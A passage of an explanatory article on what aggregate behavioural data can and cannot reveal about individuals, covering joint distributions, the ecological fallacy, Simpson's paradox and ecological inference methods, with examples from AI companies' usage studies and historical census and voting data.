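# What aggregate behavioural data can and cannot reveal about the individuals behind it

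## What does aggregate data leave out about the people it describes?

Aggregate data consists of figures that describe a group of people, such as totals, shares, averages and fitted curves. Examples include a census table, an election result by district and a monthly count of an app's users. Individual-level data keeps a separate record for each person, so an analyst can link one person's answers or actions to each other. Governments, companies and researchers rely heavily on aggregates, partly because they are easy to share and partly because a published total exposes less about any one person than a published record would. They use these aggregates to draw conclusions about people, such as what voters believe, which habits make patients ill or what customers want from a product. Some of those conclusions follow from the figures, but others need information about individuals that was lost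 when the data was aggregated.

### Where the individual drops out

Sometimes full records exist but outsiders see only totals. A statistics office may have the age, income and rent of every tenant in a town and publish separate tables of ages, incomes and rents. Outsiders can't tell from these tables whether the tenants paying the highest rents are young.

In other datasets, each record covers a visit, a click or a conversation, and nothing links it to a person. Five hundred stored conversations about tax may come from five hundred taxpayers or from five accountants. When OpenAI studies how people use its chatbot, ChatGPT, it removes this link on purpose. *Download data and methodology* explains that software strips identifying details from sampled messages and separates them from the user's account before other software sorts them by topic. This protects users, but nobody working with the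 sorted messages can check whether two came from the same person.

Even complete records can hide differences between individuals when an analyst fits one curve or one model to everybody. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a 0.1% sample of users who had signed up since October 2025, and found that six months after signing up they sent, on average, 50% more messages a day than at the start. Perhaps most of them did write about half as much again. But the average would also rise by 50% if everyone started at the same level, four-fifths never changed, and the remaining fifth came to write three and a half times as much. In that case, no individual user's rate would have risen by 50%.

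### A hundred users

Suppose an AI assistant has 100 users, of whom 60 use it for work and 60 want short answers. Each figure is a *margin*, the share of a group that has a given trait. A designer considering whether to shorten the answers people get at work needs to know how many people have both traits, and that number can't be worked out from the margins.

If 60 of 100 users use the assistant for work and 60 want short answers, then between 20 and 60 users fit both descriptions. The overlap is at least 20 because only 40 users don't use the assistant for work, so at least 20 of the people who want short answers must use it for work. It is at most 60 because only 60 people use the assistant for work. The totals allow any whole number in that range.

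| | Smallest overlap | Traits unrelated | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work use, wants short answers | 20 | 36 | 60 |
| Work use, doesn't want them | 40 | 24 | 0 |
| No work use, wants short answers | 40 | 24 | 0 |
| No work use, doesn't want them | 0 | 16 | 40 |

Each column is a *joint distribution*, which shows how traits occur together in the same people. All three columns have the same margins, but two-thirds of the work users would dislike the designer's change with the smallest overlap, while all of them would welcome it with the largest.

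The middle column's overlap, 60% of 60, holds only if the traits are unrelated, and real traits are often related. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude interview 80,508 Claude users in December 2025. Emotional support came up as a benefit of AI in 16% of interviews, and emotional dependence came up as a harm in 12%. From these two figures alone, the share of people who raised both could be anything from zero to 12%, and it would be about 2% if the two were unrelated. Because Anthropic had each person's full interview, it could count the people who raised at least one of the two. They made up 22%, which means 6% raised both, three times the chance rate. Some of that may come from the interview format, which asked people for a hopeful vision and then for developments that would run against it. Anthropic replies that a format effect should have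 been about equally strong for every pair of hopes and fears, whereas the ratio ranged from 1.6 to 3.0. That seems a fair argument that the format doesn't explain the whole pattern, but it could still explain part of it.

Suppose each of the 100 users chooses ten times between a short answer and a long one, and they pick the short answer in 600 of the 1,000 choices. Perhaps 60 people always pick the short answer and 40 always pick the long one. Statisticians call such lasting differences between people in preferences, habits or circumstances *heterogeneity*. Or perhaps all 100 people pick the short answer six times out of ten, depending on what they have just asked. An analyst who works with *pooled data*, treating the 1,000 choices as if one person had made them, would describe the same user in both cases, one who prefers short answers 60% of the time. In the first case, no such user exists.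 The difference also matters for the product. People with fixed tastes need only a settings switch, but people whose taste depends on the question would find that switch in the wrong position four times in ten if they set it to short answers, and six times in ten if they set it to long ones.

When the data covers several groups, readers can also commit the ecological fallacy by concluding that a relation found between groups holds between the individuals in them.

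### What AI companies count

Companies that run AI assistants judge what people want from a few sources, most of which no longer show individual people by the time an analyst sees them.

The largest source is samples of conversations that software has sorted by topic and purpose. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026, with shares by topic, by work or non-work use, and by age group. For the first version of these files, OpenAI sampled 100,000 messages a month and published sixteen tables. One table gives the share of messages on each topic that came from each age group, and another gives the share that were for work, but no table combines age with work. A reader can therefore look up how much of the writing help went to people aged 25 to 34, and how much of it was for work, but not how much of that age group's writing help was for work. The tables also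 count messages rather than people, so someone who sends fifty messages counts fifty times.

Anthropic runs a similar system, in which Claude answers a researcher's question about each conversation in a sample. Anthropic let three outside research groups use it to ask their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations each (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers saw the resulting categories and percentages but not the conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that each study draws its own random sample from its own time period, so researchers cannot follow a person from one study to the next.

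Ratings are another source of data. Users can give an answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and sometimes the product shows two answers side by side and asks which is better. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company looks at both, along with usage patterns, when it runs an *A/B test* on a new model, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the groups' averages. In April 2025 OpenAI also turned thumbs into a reward signal, a score that training pushes a model to raise. When ratings are used this way, the people who rate answers help to shape the model that everybody gets.

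Companies also look at which model people pick when a product offers several. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave as one reason for retiring an older model, GPT-4o, that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It had earlier brought the model back after some paying users said they preferred its warmth and conversational style. These facts are compatible because the daily share doesn't measure how much the choice matters to the people who make it.

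A daily share is also a poor guide to how many people have ever made a choice. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported that the share of users using reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the paid Plus plan. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, took this as evidence that few people had used the old menu to pick a better model. He may well be right about free users, but 7% of subscribers a day could mean that the same 7% used a reasoning model every day or that every subscriber used one about once a fortnight.

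Finally, companies survey and interview people. These methods have the advantage of producing one record per person, but that record is usually not linked to any record of what the person does. The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude, is an exception. Anthropic (2026) linked the survey answers of about 9,700 people to a sample of up to 20 of each person's sessions. The people who handed over the most work to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Unlinked surveys and usage logs could not have established that. The respondents were not typical workers, since about 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees, and Anthropic left out anyone with fewer than five sessions.

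### What people do and what they want

It is easy to confuse what a group does with what a given member does, or with what that member wants. Of the 100 users, 60 use the assistant for work, so a guess that a particular user does so will be wrong four times in ten. Even a complete log of that user's work requests would not show whether they want the assistant to do more of their job or less.

What people do can differ systematically from what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a media platform that tries to make its users better off but observes only their engagement, while the users make choices in the moment that conflict with what they want. These users can have long sessions and get very little out of them. The platform can also make changes that raise engagement steadily until people abruptly quit. Whether more engagement means happier users depends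 on the direction in which the platform has changed its content. This result is theoretical, so it shows that engagement can mislead a well-meaning platform, but not how often it does.

The interviews with Claude users point to a milder kind of gap. Many people began by talking about productivity, and when the interviewer asked what that would make possible for them, Anthropic found other priorities underneath. A wish to automate e-mail became a wish for more time with family. A usage log would contain only the e-mails. (An interviewer who asks for a deeper hope will tend to be given one, so the family answer needn't be the truer of the two.)

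### What aggregates are good for

For the many decisions that depend only on the group, aggregates can be more useful than any amount of knowledge about particular people. Forecasting totals is the clearest case, because individual quirks cancel out. Suppose each of a million users has a one in a hundred chance of asking about tax on a given day, independently of the others. Nobody can predict whether a particular user will ask, but the total will nearly always be within about 200 of the expected 10,000, or 2%.

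Real people do not behave independently of one another, but much of what they share follows regular patterns that show up clearly in totals. Anthropic found that personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and that requests for recipes are 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed about as common on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th. A company can use totals like these to decide how much computing capacity to reserve for an April evening without knowing who will use it.

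Aggregates are also useful for tracking change. OpenAI has followed the share of messages from users aged 35 and over in 111 countries, comparing each country with its own average in the second quarter of 2025. This comparison removes any error that stays constant, such as a fixed proportion of people who misstate their age, but it doesn't show why the share changed. The share could rise because older people joined, because existing older users wrote more, or because younger people wrote less.

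Aggregates are also good for measuring the average effect in a randomised experiment. Each person has two potential outcomes, one with the new version of a product (or a new drug) and one without it, but only one of them ever happens. As *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials* explains, the effect on any single person is therefore unobservable. The average treatment effect is the average outcome if everyone had received the new version minus the average outcome if nobody had, or E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so each group's outcomes can be used to estimate what would have happened to the other. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* also says that researchers can often estimate the average effect even though they typically can't compute the individual ones.

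An A/B test measures the share of users each version satisfies, but not how many individuals would gain or lose from a switch. Suppose that in a large test the old version satisfies 50% of its users and the new one 60% of theirs. The new version might win over 10 people in every hundred and lose nobody, or it might win over 50 and lose 40. A company that has to give everyone the same version, and wants as many satisfied users as possible, can act on the average gain of 10 points without knowing which is true. A company that could offer both versions, or that worries about who might be among the 40, needs to know which. Medicine has the same difficulty, and *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* warns that even an unbiased average may have limited practical value when a treatment's effects vary widely between patients.

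## Why can a pattern across groups reverse among the people in them?

Sociologists in the first half of the twentieth century often wanted to explain how people voted or why boys became delinquent, but had figures only for areas. They compared districts, cities or states and drew conclusions about the people who lived there. In 1950 the sociologist William S. Robinson showed in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* that such conclusions can be badly wrong about the strength of a relation, and sometimes about its direction.

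### Robinson's census figures

Robinson worked with the 97 million people aged ten or over in the 1930 US census. He calculated correlations, which measure how closely two things vary together on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. An individual correlation compares people. The one for race and illiteracy is positive if Black people are more often illiterate than white people. An ecological correlation compares areas, and is positive if areas with a larger Black share have higher illiteracy rates. ("Ecological" refers here to groups living in areas and has nothing to do with nature.)

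| | Between nine census divisions | Between 48 states | Between individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illiteracy and being Black | 0.946 | 0.773 | 0.203 |
| Illiteracy and foreign birth | −0.619 | −0.526 | 0.118 |

Illiteracy was more common among Black people (16%) than white people (under 3%). The figure is still only 0.203 because most Black people could read and write, and most of the 3.9 million people who couldn't were white. A person's race was a weak guide to whether they could read, even though a state's racial make-up was a strong guide to its illiteracy rate.

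The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy changes sign between individuals and states. About 10% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the US, yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. Robinson didn't explain why. The usual explanation, which *Elliptical Insights* (2013) repeats, is that immigrants tended to settle in regions where literacy was already above average. Their arrival raised a state's illiteracy rate somewhat, but from a low starting point.

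In 2011 the sociologist Manfred te Grotenhuis and two colleagues found that Robinson had used the wrong state figures. With the correct figures, the state-level correlation for foreign birth is −0.46 instead of −0.53, so the reversal stands. Robinson's paper is among the most cited in social science methodology, yet its small errors went unnoticed for a long time, as Starmans (2018) notes in *Expeditie Robinson*.

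Before Robinson, the psychologist Edward Thorndike wrote a 1939 paper on the fallacy of attributing group correlations to individuals. Gelman (2011), in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*, cites it as an example of psychometricians reaching an idea long before others. Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, traces the later term "ecological fallacy" to a 1958 paper by the sociologist Hanan Selvin.

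### Between groups and within them

Suppose a country has two regions of 1,000 people each.

| | Foreign-born | Illiterate foreign-born | Native-born | Illiterate native-born | Illiteracy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 300 | 30 | 700 | 14 | 4.4% |
| South | 50 | 5 | 950 | 76 | 8.1% |
| Whole country | 350 | 35 | 1,650 | 90 | 6.25% |

In both the North and the South, 10% of immigrants are illiterate. The rate among natives is lower, at 2% in the North and 8% in the South. But the North has six times as many immigrants and about half the overall illiteracy rate, so someone who had only the regional percentages might well conclude that immigrants are more likely than natives to be literate.

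Robinson's formula shows how the regional correlation and the individual one fit together. Rearranged slightly, it is

r = √(S × T) × r_between + √((1 − S) × (1 − T)) × r_within

r is the correlation between the two traits among all individuals, r_between is their correlation across group averages, weighted by group size, and r_within is their correlation among people in the same group, averaged over groups. S is the share of the variation in the first trait that lies between groups. For foreign birth, S would be 1 if each region contained only immigrants or only natives, and 0 if every region had the same percentage of immigrants. T is the same share for the second trait.

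In the invented country, S is 0.11 and T is 0.006. The correlation between the regions is −1, because two points always lie on a straight line and this one slopes downward. Within regions it is 0.102. The formula gives r = 0.025 × (−1) + 0.942 × 0.102, or about 0.07. The regional pattern hardly affects the result, because nearly all the variation is between people who live in the same region. An analyst with only regional totals could calculate the −1, but not the correlation within regions or the one across all individuals.

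Because the two weights add up to at most 1, a positive individual correlation can equal the correlation between groups only if the correlation within groups is at least as strong as the individual one. Robinson thought the within-group correlation was never that strong in practice, because people in one area are relatively alike. But in his second example, the individual correlation for foreign birth was +0.118 and the part of it between states was negative, so the correlation within states must have been larger than 0.118. His practical conclusion still holds, because the individual and between-group correlations are equal only if the within-group correlation has exactly the right strength, and nothing makes that likely.

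If a company split its users at random into several hundred groups, the group averages for two traits would differ a little by chance, and they would correlate about as strongly as the traits do among individual users. Real groups can show a different pattern because people end up in them for reasons, such as work, money or family, that are often connected to the traits under study.

Averaging also makes correlations look stronger because it removes most of the differences between people in the same place. Merging 48 states into nine divisions raised Robinson's correlation for race from 0.773 to 0.946, though the people were the same. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a critique of research based on county figures, gives an extreme example of sixteen invented people in four groups, where the group averages correlate at 0.998 and the individual values at −0.07. A near-perfect correlation across countries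 or states is therefore no evidence of even a modest one across people.

*When Numbers Mislead Us* (Charpentier, 2025) plots countries by cigarette consumption and life expectancy, and people live longer in the countries where consumption is higher. Heavy-smoking countries such as Japan and France were also rich, with good health care. Nobody concludes that smoking lengthens life, because there is so much evidence about individual smokers, but a similar pattern in less familiar variables might well have fooled people.

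The same reversal can occur when the group is one person's actions over time. Kurz simulated 50 typists on 50 occasions each, using an example from the methodologist Ellen Hamaker. Faster typists made fewer typos, with a correlation of about −0.7 between people. But when a given typist sped up, that typist tended to make more typos, with a correlation of around 0.3. Similarly, an AI company might find that its heaviest users are its happiest, but a light user would not necessarily become happier by using the product more.

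### Simpson's paradox

A pattern can reverse even when the data include a record for every person. Suppose a company knows which of two versions of a product each user has, whether they are an expert or a novice, and whether they are satisfied.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied experts | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Satisfied novices | 10 of 20 (50%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
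| All satisfied users | 82 of 100 (82%) | 67 of 100 (67%) |

Version B does better with both experts and novices but worse overall. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relation in a whole population disappears or reverses in every subgroup. It is named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who described it in a 1951 paper, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) traces the observation to Karl Pearson in 1899 and George Udny Yule in 1903.

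Each overall score is an average weighted by the mix of users, and that mix differs between the versions. Version A scores 82 (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50) because four in five of its users are experts, who are easier to satisfy. Version B scores 67 (0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60). If half the users of each version were experts, A would score 70 and B 77.5. Early Covid-19 figures showed the same kind of reversal. The share of known cases who died was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group.

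This kind of reversal can happen only if one version has a larger share of experts among its users, so an experiment that gives both versions the same mix of users rules it out. A large A/B test gives them nearly the same mix. The reversal also requires A's satisfaction rate among experts to be higher than B's among novices. Otherwise, no mix of users could have put A ahead.

The company needs to know how users became experts before it can choose between the overall figures and the figures split by expertise. If the users were experts or novices before they got the product, B is the better version, and A's lead reflects only who happened to be using it. But if all 200 began as novices, the company assigned the versions at random, and A taught far more people to become experts, then the overall figures are the right ones, because splitting the users by expertise hides the main thing A does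 well. The table would be identical in both cases, so the company can't use it to determine which one applies.

A medical example has the same structure. Contraceptive pills can promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause clots. A researcher who wants the pill's total effect should not compare users with non-users separately among pregnant and non-pregnant women, because that leaves out the clots the pill avoids by preventing pregnancy.

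The computer scientist Judea Pearl thinks Simpson's paradox surprises people because they treat the rates as causal effects. If switching to B made both experts and novices more likely to be satisfied, without changing who was an expert, then switching everyone to B could not lower the overall satisfaction rate. This explanation seems right to me, though it doesn't make people any better at spotting reversals.

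*Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) describes five experiments in which participants read about a fictional university where women did better than men in each graduate school but worse overall, because more of them applied to the more selective one. Participants correctly identified that one school was more selective, that more women applied to it and that women did better in each school. They still concluded from the overall figures that the university discriminated against women.

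Nobody knows how common such reversals are. In one simulation of random tables, 1.67% showed a full reversal. Kievit and colleagues find that worryingly high given how seldom researchers report one, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the same result as a sign that reversals are rare. Random tables are a poor model of behavioural data, though, because real users sort themselves into groups. Lerman's *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (2017) gives several examples from studies of online behaviour, where subgroups differ in both size and habits, and argues that these differences make reversals more likely.

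Writers don't always separate Simpson's paradox from Robinson's. Kurz treats the ecological fallacy as something of a special case of Simpson's paradox. *Elliptical Insights* distinguishes the two paradoxes by comparing the slope among people within the same group with the slope for group averages and the slope for everybody pooled together. In Simpson's paradox the pooled slope has the opposite sign to the within-group slope, while in Robinson's the slope for group averages does. The pooled slope always lies between the other two, so a Simpson reversal always comes with a Robinson reversal, but a Robinson reversal can occur without a Simpson one. In the invented country, for example, immigrants are more often illiterate within each region and in the country as a whole, and only the regional averages show the opposite pattern.

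An analyst facing Simpson's paradox has the individual records and must decide whether to split them into groups, while an analyst with only group averages must either find individual records or make assumptions about them.

### When the group itself matters

Robinson assumed that anyone who correlates areas wants to learn about individuals. The sociologist Herbert Menzel replied later in 1950 that a correlation between areas can be informative in its own right, because it may reflect causes that belong to the area and not to any one resident. Researchers now call these *contextual effects*, in which the make-up of a group affects its members beyond the effect of their own traits.

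In the Prussian data from sociologist Émile Durkheim's study of suicide, the subject of Selvin's 1958 paper, provinces with more Protestants had more suicides. This appears to be because suicide rates among non-Protestants were highest in the provinces with the most Protestants, according to Lancaster University's *Methods for Spatially Aggregated Data*. The provincial pattern therefore doesn't show that Protestants were more likely to kill themselves.

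The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh gives a similar example, reported by Harvard Medical School. In the 1968 US presidential election, the segregationist George Wallace won a larger share of the vote in regions with a larger Black population, but surveys after the election found that Black people were less likely than others to vote for him. Firebaugh infers that other voters were more likely to choose Wallace when they lived in areas with many Black residents. The regional correlation would have misled anyone using it to work out how Black people voted, but it did reflect how their neighbours voted.

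A simple model covers both cases. Suppose a person's outcome equals a + b × (own trait) + c × (share of the group with that trait), plus individual variation unrelated to either. The slope among people within a group is b, and the slope between group averages is b + c. The two slopes are equal exactly when c is zero.

But a nonzero c does not prove a contextual effect. In Robinson's data, c is negative for foreign birth, presumably because immigrants chose states with high literacy rather than because their presence improved natives' literacy. In the Wallace example, white voters may have reacted to their Black neighbours, or they may have backed segregation for other reasons in the parts of the South where many Black people lived. Group figures alone can't even separate b from c, so they identify neither individual nor contextual effects, as the epidemiologist Sander Greenland points out.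 Researchers do better with *multilevel* studies, which combine data on people with data on their groups.

In *Revisiting Robinson*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) used the 1930 census to model each person's odds of being illiterate from their race, their birthplace and whether their state had Jim Crow laws segregating its schools. The racial and immigrant make-up of the states did not account for the large differences in illiteracy between them. Illiteracy was higher in Jim Crow states among both Black and white people, and its association with the laws was strongest for Black people. Once the model allowed for differences between states, the individual-level associations of race and birthplace with illiteracy became considerably weaker.

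Robinson's correlation of 0.203 therefore depends partly on where Black Americans lived and what schooling those states gave them. The study can't cleanly separate the effect of segregation laws from that of everything else the Southern states had in common, such as poverty, but it shows that an analysis of individuals alone would have missed the states' part in the result. Subramanian called Robinson's calculations "flawless" at the time, but two years later he co-authored te Grotenhuis's correction of them.

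Reasoning from individuals to groups can fail in the same way, which researchers call the *atomistic* or *individualistic* fallacy. *Elliptical Insights* asks readers to imagine that, within each country, richer people die less often of heart disease. That would not mean richer countries have less heart disease, because a richer country might also have more fast food and larger portions, which affect everyone in it. A company could make this mistake by noticing that individuals with an AI assistant finish their work sooner than their colleagues, and inferring that a firm where everyone has one will finish its projects sooner. The projects may be waiting for approvals that the assistant doesn't speed up.

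Researchers arguably now take Robinson's warning too far. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes a widespread belief among epidemiologists that individual-level associations are inherently closer to the causal truth than group-level ones. *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation* notes that many papers still list the ecological fallacy among their limitations even when they model individual outcomes with multilevel methods. Yet group-level studies are sometimes right about individuals. In *Three Criteria for Ecological Fallacy*, Idrovo (2011) discusses radioactive iodine and thyroid cancer in Ukraine, where group comparisons had suggested a link despite crude dose estimates and poor control for other causes. A large study that followed individuals later confirmed the link.

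## How much about individuals can be recovered from group totals?

Ecological inference means estimating individual-level relations from group totals, with stated assumptions. After Robinson showed in 1950 that a relation between places can't be used as a substitute for one between people, researchers looked for safer ways to use the same figures. In 1953 the sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis published a method that needs no assumptions but gives only a range, which is often wide. That year the statistician Leo Goodman published a method that gives a single number, but only under an assumption that can't be confirmed from the totals. Most later methods build on one or both.

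### What the totals alone imply

Suppose that in one region 60% of people belong to a group, G, and 70% of people want a policy, X. As with the 100 users of the AI assistant, the totals limit the overlap. Between 30 and 60 of every 100 people both belong to G and want X, so the share of G that wants X (G's rate) is between 50% and 100%. Of the 40 people outside G, between 10 and 40 want X, so the others' rate is between 25% and 100%.

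To write this generally, let g be G's share of a region's people and t the share of everyone there who wants X. Let a be G's rate and b the others' rate. The total has to add up:

t = g × a + (1 − g) × b

Duncan and Davis's *bounds* are the lowest and highest values consistent with the published figures. They follow from this equation and the fact that no rate can be below 0 or above 1.

| | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
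|---|---|---|
| G's rate, a | (t − (1 − g)) / g, or 0 if that is negative | t / g, or 1 if that is above 1 |
| Others' rate, b | (t − g) / (1 − g), or 0 if that is negative | t / (1 − g), or 1 if that is above 1 |

Each region's totals leave only one number unknown, because the rate in G determines the rate among everyone else. In this example, if everyone in G wants X, 25% of the others do, and if half of G wants it, all of the others do.

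The bounds on G's rate narrow as G makes up more of the region. If G's share is g, not knowing what everyone else wants leaves G's rate uncertain by at most (1 − g) / g. That is 67 points when G makes up 60% of the region, but only about 5 points when G makes up 95%. If 70% of people in the second region want X, G's rate there must lie between 68% and 74%, but the rate among the other residents could be anything from 0 to 100%. The bounds also narrow when hardly anyone, or nearly everyone, wants X. If only 3% of people in the first region wanted X, G's rate could not be above 5%.

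Figures for many regions can give much tighter bounds than one national total. Suppose a country has two regions of 1,000 people. In the first, 95% of people belong to group G and 90% want X. In the second, 5% belong to G and 20% want X. Between 850 and 900 of G's members in the first region must want X, and between 0 and 50 in the second. Across the country, between 85% and 95% of G's members therefore want X. Someone who had only the national totals, with 50% in G and 55% wanting X, could conclude only that the share was between 10% and 100%.

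Real regions are seldom so segregated. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) uses totals for 3,115 US counties to calculate bounds for the gap in Covid-19 vaccination rates between Republicans and other voters. Without further assumptions, the Republican rate could have been anywhere from 77 percentage points lower to 53 points higher, so the county totals didn't show which group had the higher rate.

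### Goodman's regression

Goodman's method gets further by comparing regions. The equation for a region's total can be rearranged as

t = b + (a − b) × g

If a and b are the same in every region, this describes a straight line. An analyst can plot each region's t against its g, fit a line and read off the others' rate where g is 0 and G's rate where g is 1. Suppose a second region has 30% of its people in G and 55% wanting X. Between the two regions, t rises by 15 points as g rises by 30, so the line gives an estimate that 40% of the others and 90% of G want X.

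The rates can vary between regions, as long as the variation is unrelated to G's share of the region. The identifying assumption is that members of G behave the same on average whether they live mostly among their own group or mostly among others, and that the same is true of everyone else. Goodman himself warned against assuming this, as Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026) point out in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*.

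The method fails badly when the assumption is wrong. In each of three equally sized regions, for example, the share of people who want X might equal the share who belong to G.

| G's share | Share wanting X | If only G wants X: G / others | If neighbours want the same: G / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 100% / 0% | 20% / 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% / 0% | 50% / 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 100% / 0% | 80% / 80% |
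| All regions | 50% | 100% / 0% | 62% / 38% |

Goodman's line runs from 0 to 100%, so his method estimates that everyone in G wants X and nobody else does. But the totals would be the same if, within each region, members of G and their neighbours wanted X at the same rate. G's overall rate would then be 62% and the others' 38%, only because more of G's members live where X is popular. All three regions lie exactly on the line in both cases, so even a perfect fit is no evidence for Goodman's assumption. The bounds allow any rate from 40% to 100% for G, so they are also consistent with both cases.

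The last column uses the *neighbourhood model*, which David Freedman and four colleagues proposed in a 1991 paper on voting-rights cases. Elzayn and colleagues show that the gap it estimates between the groups always equals Goodman's gap multiplied by the share of the variation in group membership that lies between regions (S in Robinson's formula). Here that share is 0.24, so Goodman's gap of 100 points becomes 24. The neighbourhood model is generally no safer than Goodman's method. It assumes that two groups in the same place don't differ, and if that is true within every precinct, it generally can't also be true within whole counties.

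Goodman's regression can also give impossible answers, because few regions are entirely G or entirely not G and the line has to extend beyond the data. Using anonymous records of individual ballots, Kuriwaki and McCartan found that 16% of Joe Biden's voters in part of Wisconsin's 8th congressional district in 2020 also voted for the Republican congressman, Mike Gallagher. A line fitted to the precinct totals gives 9%, and implies that 102% of Donald Trump's voters chose Gallagher.

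A line fitted to group totals can also slope the wrong way. The line for North Carolina's counties in 1968 suggests that Black voters favoured George Wallace, but in a survey only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for him. The slope is wrong because white voters supported Wallace more strongly in areas with many Black residents, which breaks Goodman's assumption. In South Carolina the line slopes the other way.

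The assumption would be safe if people ended up in regions at random, but then every region would have nearly the same mix of people, and an analyst would have little variation from which to estimate a slope.

### King's method and its critics

The political scientist Gary King combined the two 1953 methods in a 1997 book, *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*. He started from the fact that a region's totals allow only certain pairs of rates. In the first region above, the pairs run from 50% for G and 100% for the others to 100% for G and 25% for the others. Plotting G's rate against the others' rate gives a straight line.

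King's model treats each region's true pair of rates as a random draw from a single bell-shaped distribution, cut off at the edges of the square so that no rate is below 0 or above 100%. The software finds the distribution that best fits all the regions' lines, then places each region at a likely point on its line. Averaging the regions' estimated rates for G, weighted by how many members of G live in each region, gives an estimate of G's overall rate.

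Suppose rates of about 90% for G and 40% for the others fit most regions, but in one region, where 60% of people belong to G, only 50% want X. G's rate there can't be 90%, because it would be only 83% even if everyone who wanted X belonged to G. King's method estimates a pair of rates that matches the region's total, such as 75% for G and 12.5% for the others. How much it lowers each rate depends on how much each group's rate seems to vary between regions. Goodman's regression gives no estimates for individual regions, and it can produce impossible rates.

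However, King's model draws each region's pair without regard to G's share of the region, which is the same assumption Goodman made. The political scientists Douglas Rivers and Jeffrey Lewis made this criticism soon after the book appeared, and Kuriwaki and McCartan show it algebraically. Lewis accepted that King's method gives more precise estimates than ordinary regression when the assumption holds, but the method does not make the assumption true. Tight bounds can partly correct a wrong estimate, but when the bounds are wide, the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption.

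Freedman and colleagues were among the book's critics in 1998. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (McCartan and Kuriwaki, 2026) cites their review for the complaint that researchers in the field seldom state the assumptions behind their estimates, even though these assumptions are often extremely strong. The neighbourhood model illustrates the danger, since it fits the same totals but gives a very different answer.

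One unusual place can spoil an estimate. Kuriwaki and McCartan simulated 20 precincts in which the assumption held and the true rate in the group of interest was 50.8%. Goodman's regression gave 50.9% and King's method 51.1%. They then added one precinct where the group made up 90% of residents and all its members chose the outcome. The true rate rose to 53%, but Goodman's estimate was more than 40 points too high, and King's was not much better.

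### Assuming only a direction

Elzayn and colleagues take a middle course and narrow Duncan and Davis's bounds by assuming only the direction of certain differences. They consider two. The first, B, measures how much more G's members want X than other people in the same region do, on average. The second, W, measures how much more people want X, compared with others in their own group, when they live where G's share is larger. Goodman's method is correct on average if W is zero, and the neighbourhood model if B is zero. The errors are otherwise

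Goodman's gap − true gap = W / (variance of G's share across regions)

neighbourhood model's gap − true gap = −B / (variance of G membership across individuals)

If B and W are both positive, Goodman's gap is too high and the neighbourhood model's is too low. If both are negative, Goodman's is too low and the neighbourhood model's is too high. Either way, the true gap lies between the two estimates, which are 24 and 100 points in the three-region example. Elzayn and colleagues call the case where B and W have the same sign *contextual reinforcement*, because the surroundings push people in the same direction as their own group membership does.

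They argue that vaccination in the US meets the condition. Republicans were more sceptical of the vaccine than Democrats in the same county, and local norms and policies in heavily Republican counties probably discouraged everybody. To check, they matched health records to voter registrations for about 1.3 million people, and both differences had the expected sign. However, the matched people were not a representative sample, and their party was measured by registration, while the county figures were based on votes. Under the condition, the Republican vaccination rate was between 5.5 and 47.9 percentage points below that of other voters. That range is a third as wide as the one from bounds alone and excludes a gap of zero, but it is still too wide to show whether the gap was modest or very large.

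The Wallace vote shows how the condition can mislead. Black voters were far less likely than their white neighbours to support him, so B was negative. White voters supported him more in North Carolina counties with more Black residents, so W was positive. An analyst who assumed contextual reinforcement would have wrongly concluded that Black voters were more likely than white voters to choose Wallace. A sign assumption is weaker than Goodman's, but it still needs evidence from outside the totals.

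### Comparing like with like

Analysts can instead apply Goodman's assumption only among similar places. McCartan and Kuriwaki call this weaker assumption *coarsening at random*. It means that among regions with the same measured characteristics, such as income, age and population density, G's share and the region's size are unrelated to how G's members or anyone else there behaves. Without any characteristics in the model, white voters in Seattle would need to have the same preferences on average as white voters in a heavily Republican rural county in Georgia. If the model includes the right characteristics, the analyst compares Seattle only with similar places.

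Their estimator works in several steps:

1. Fit a regression of the regions' totals on the groups' shares, letting each group's rate depend on the regions' characteristics. The total must be a straight-line function of the shares because of the adding-up equation, but the dependence on characteristics can follow almost any curve.
2. Use the regression to predict, for every region, what the total would be if everyone there belonged to G and the region's characteristics stayed the same.
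3. Average these predictions, weighted by how many members of G live in each region.
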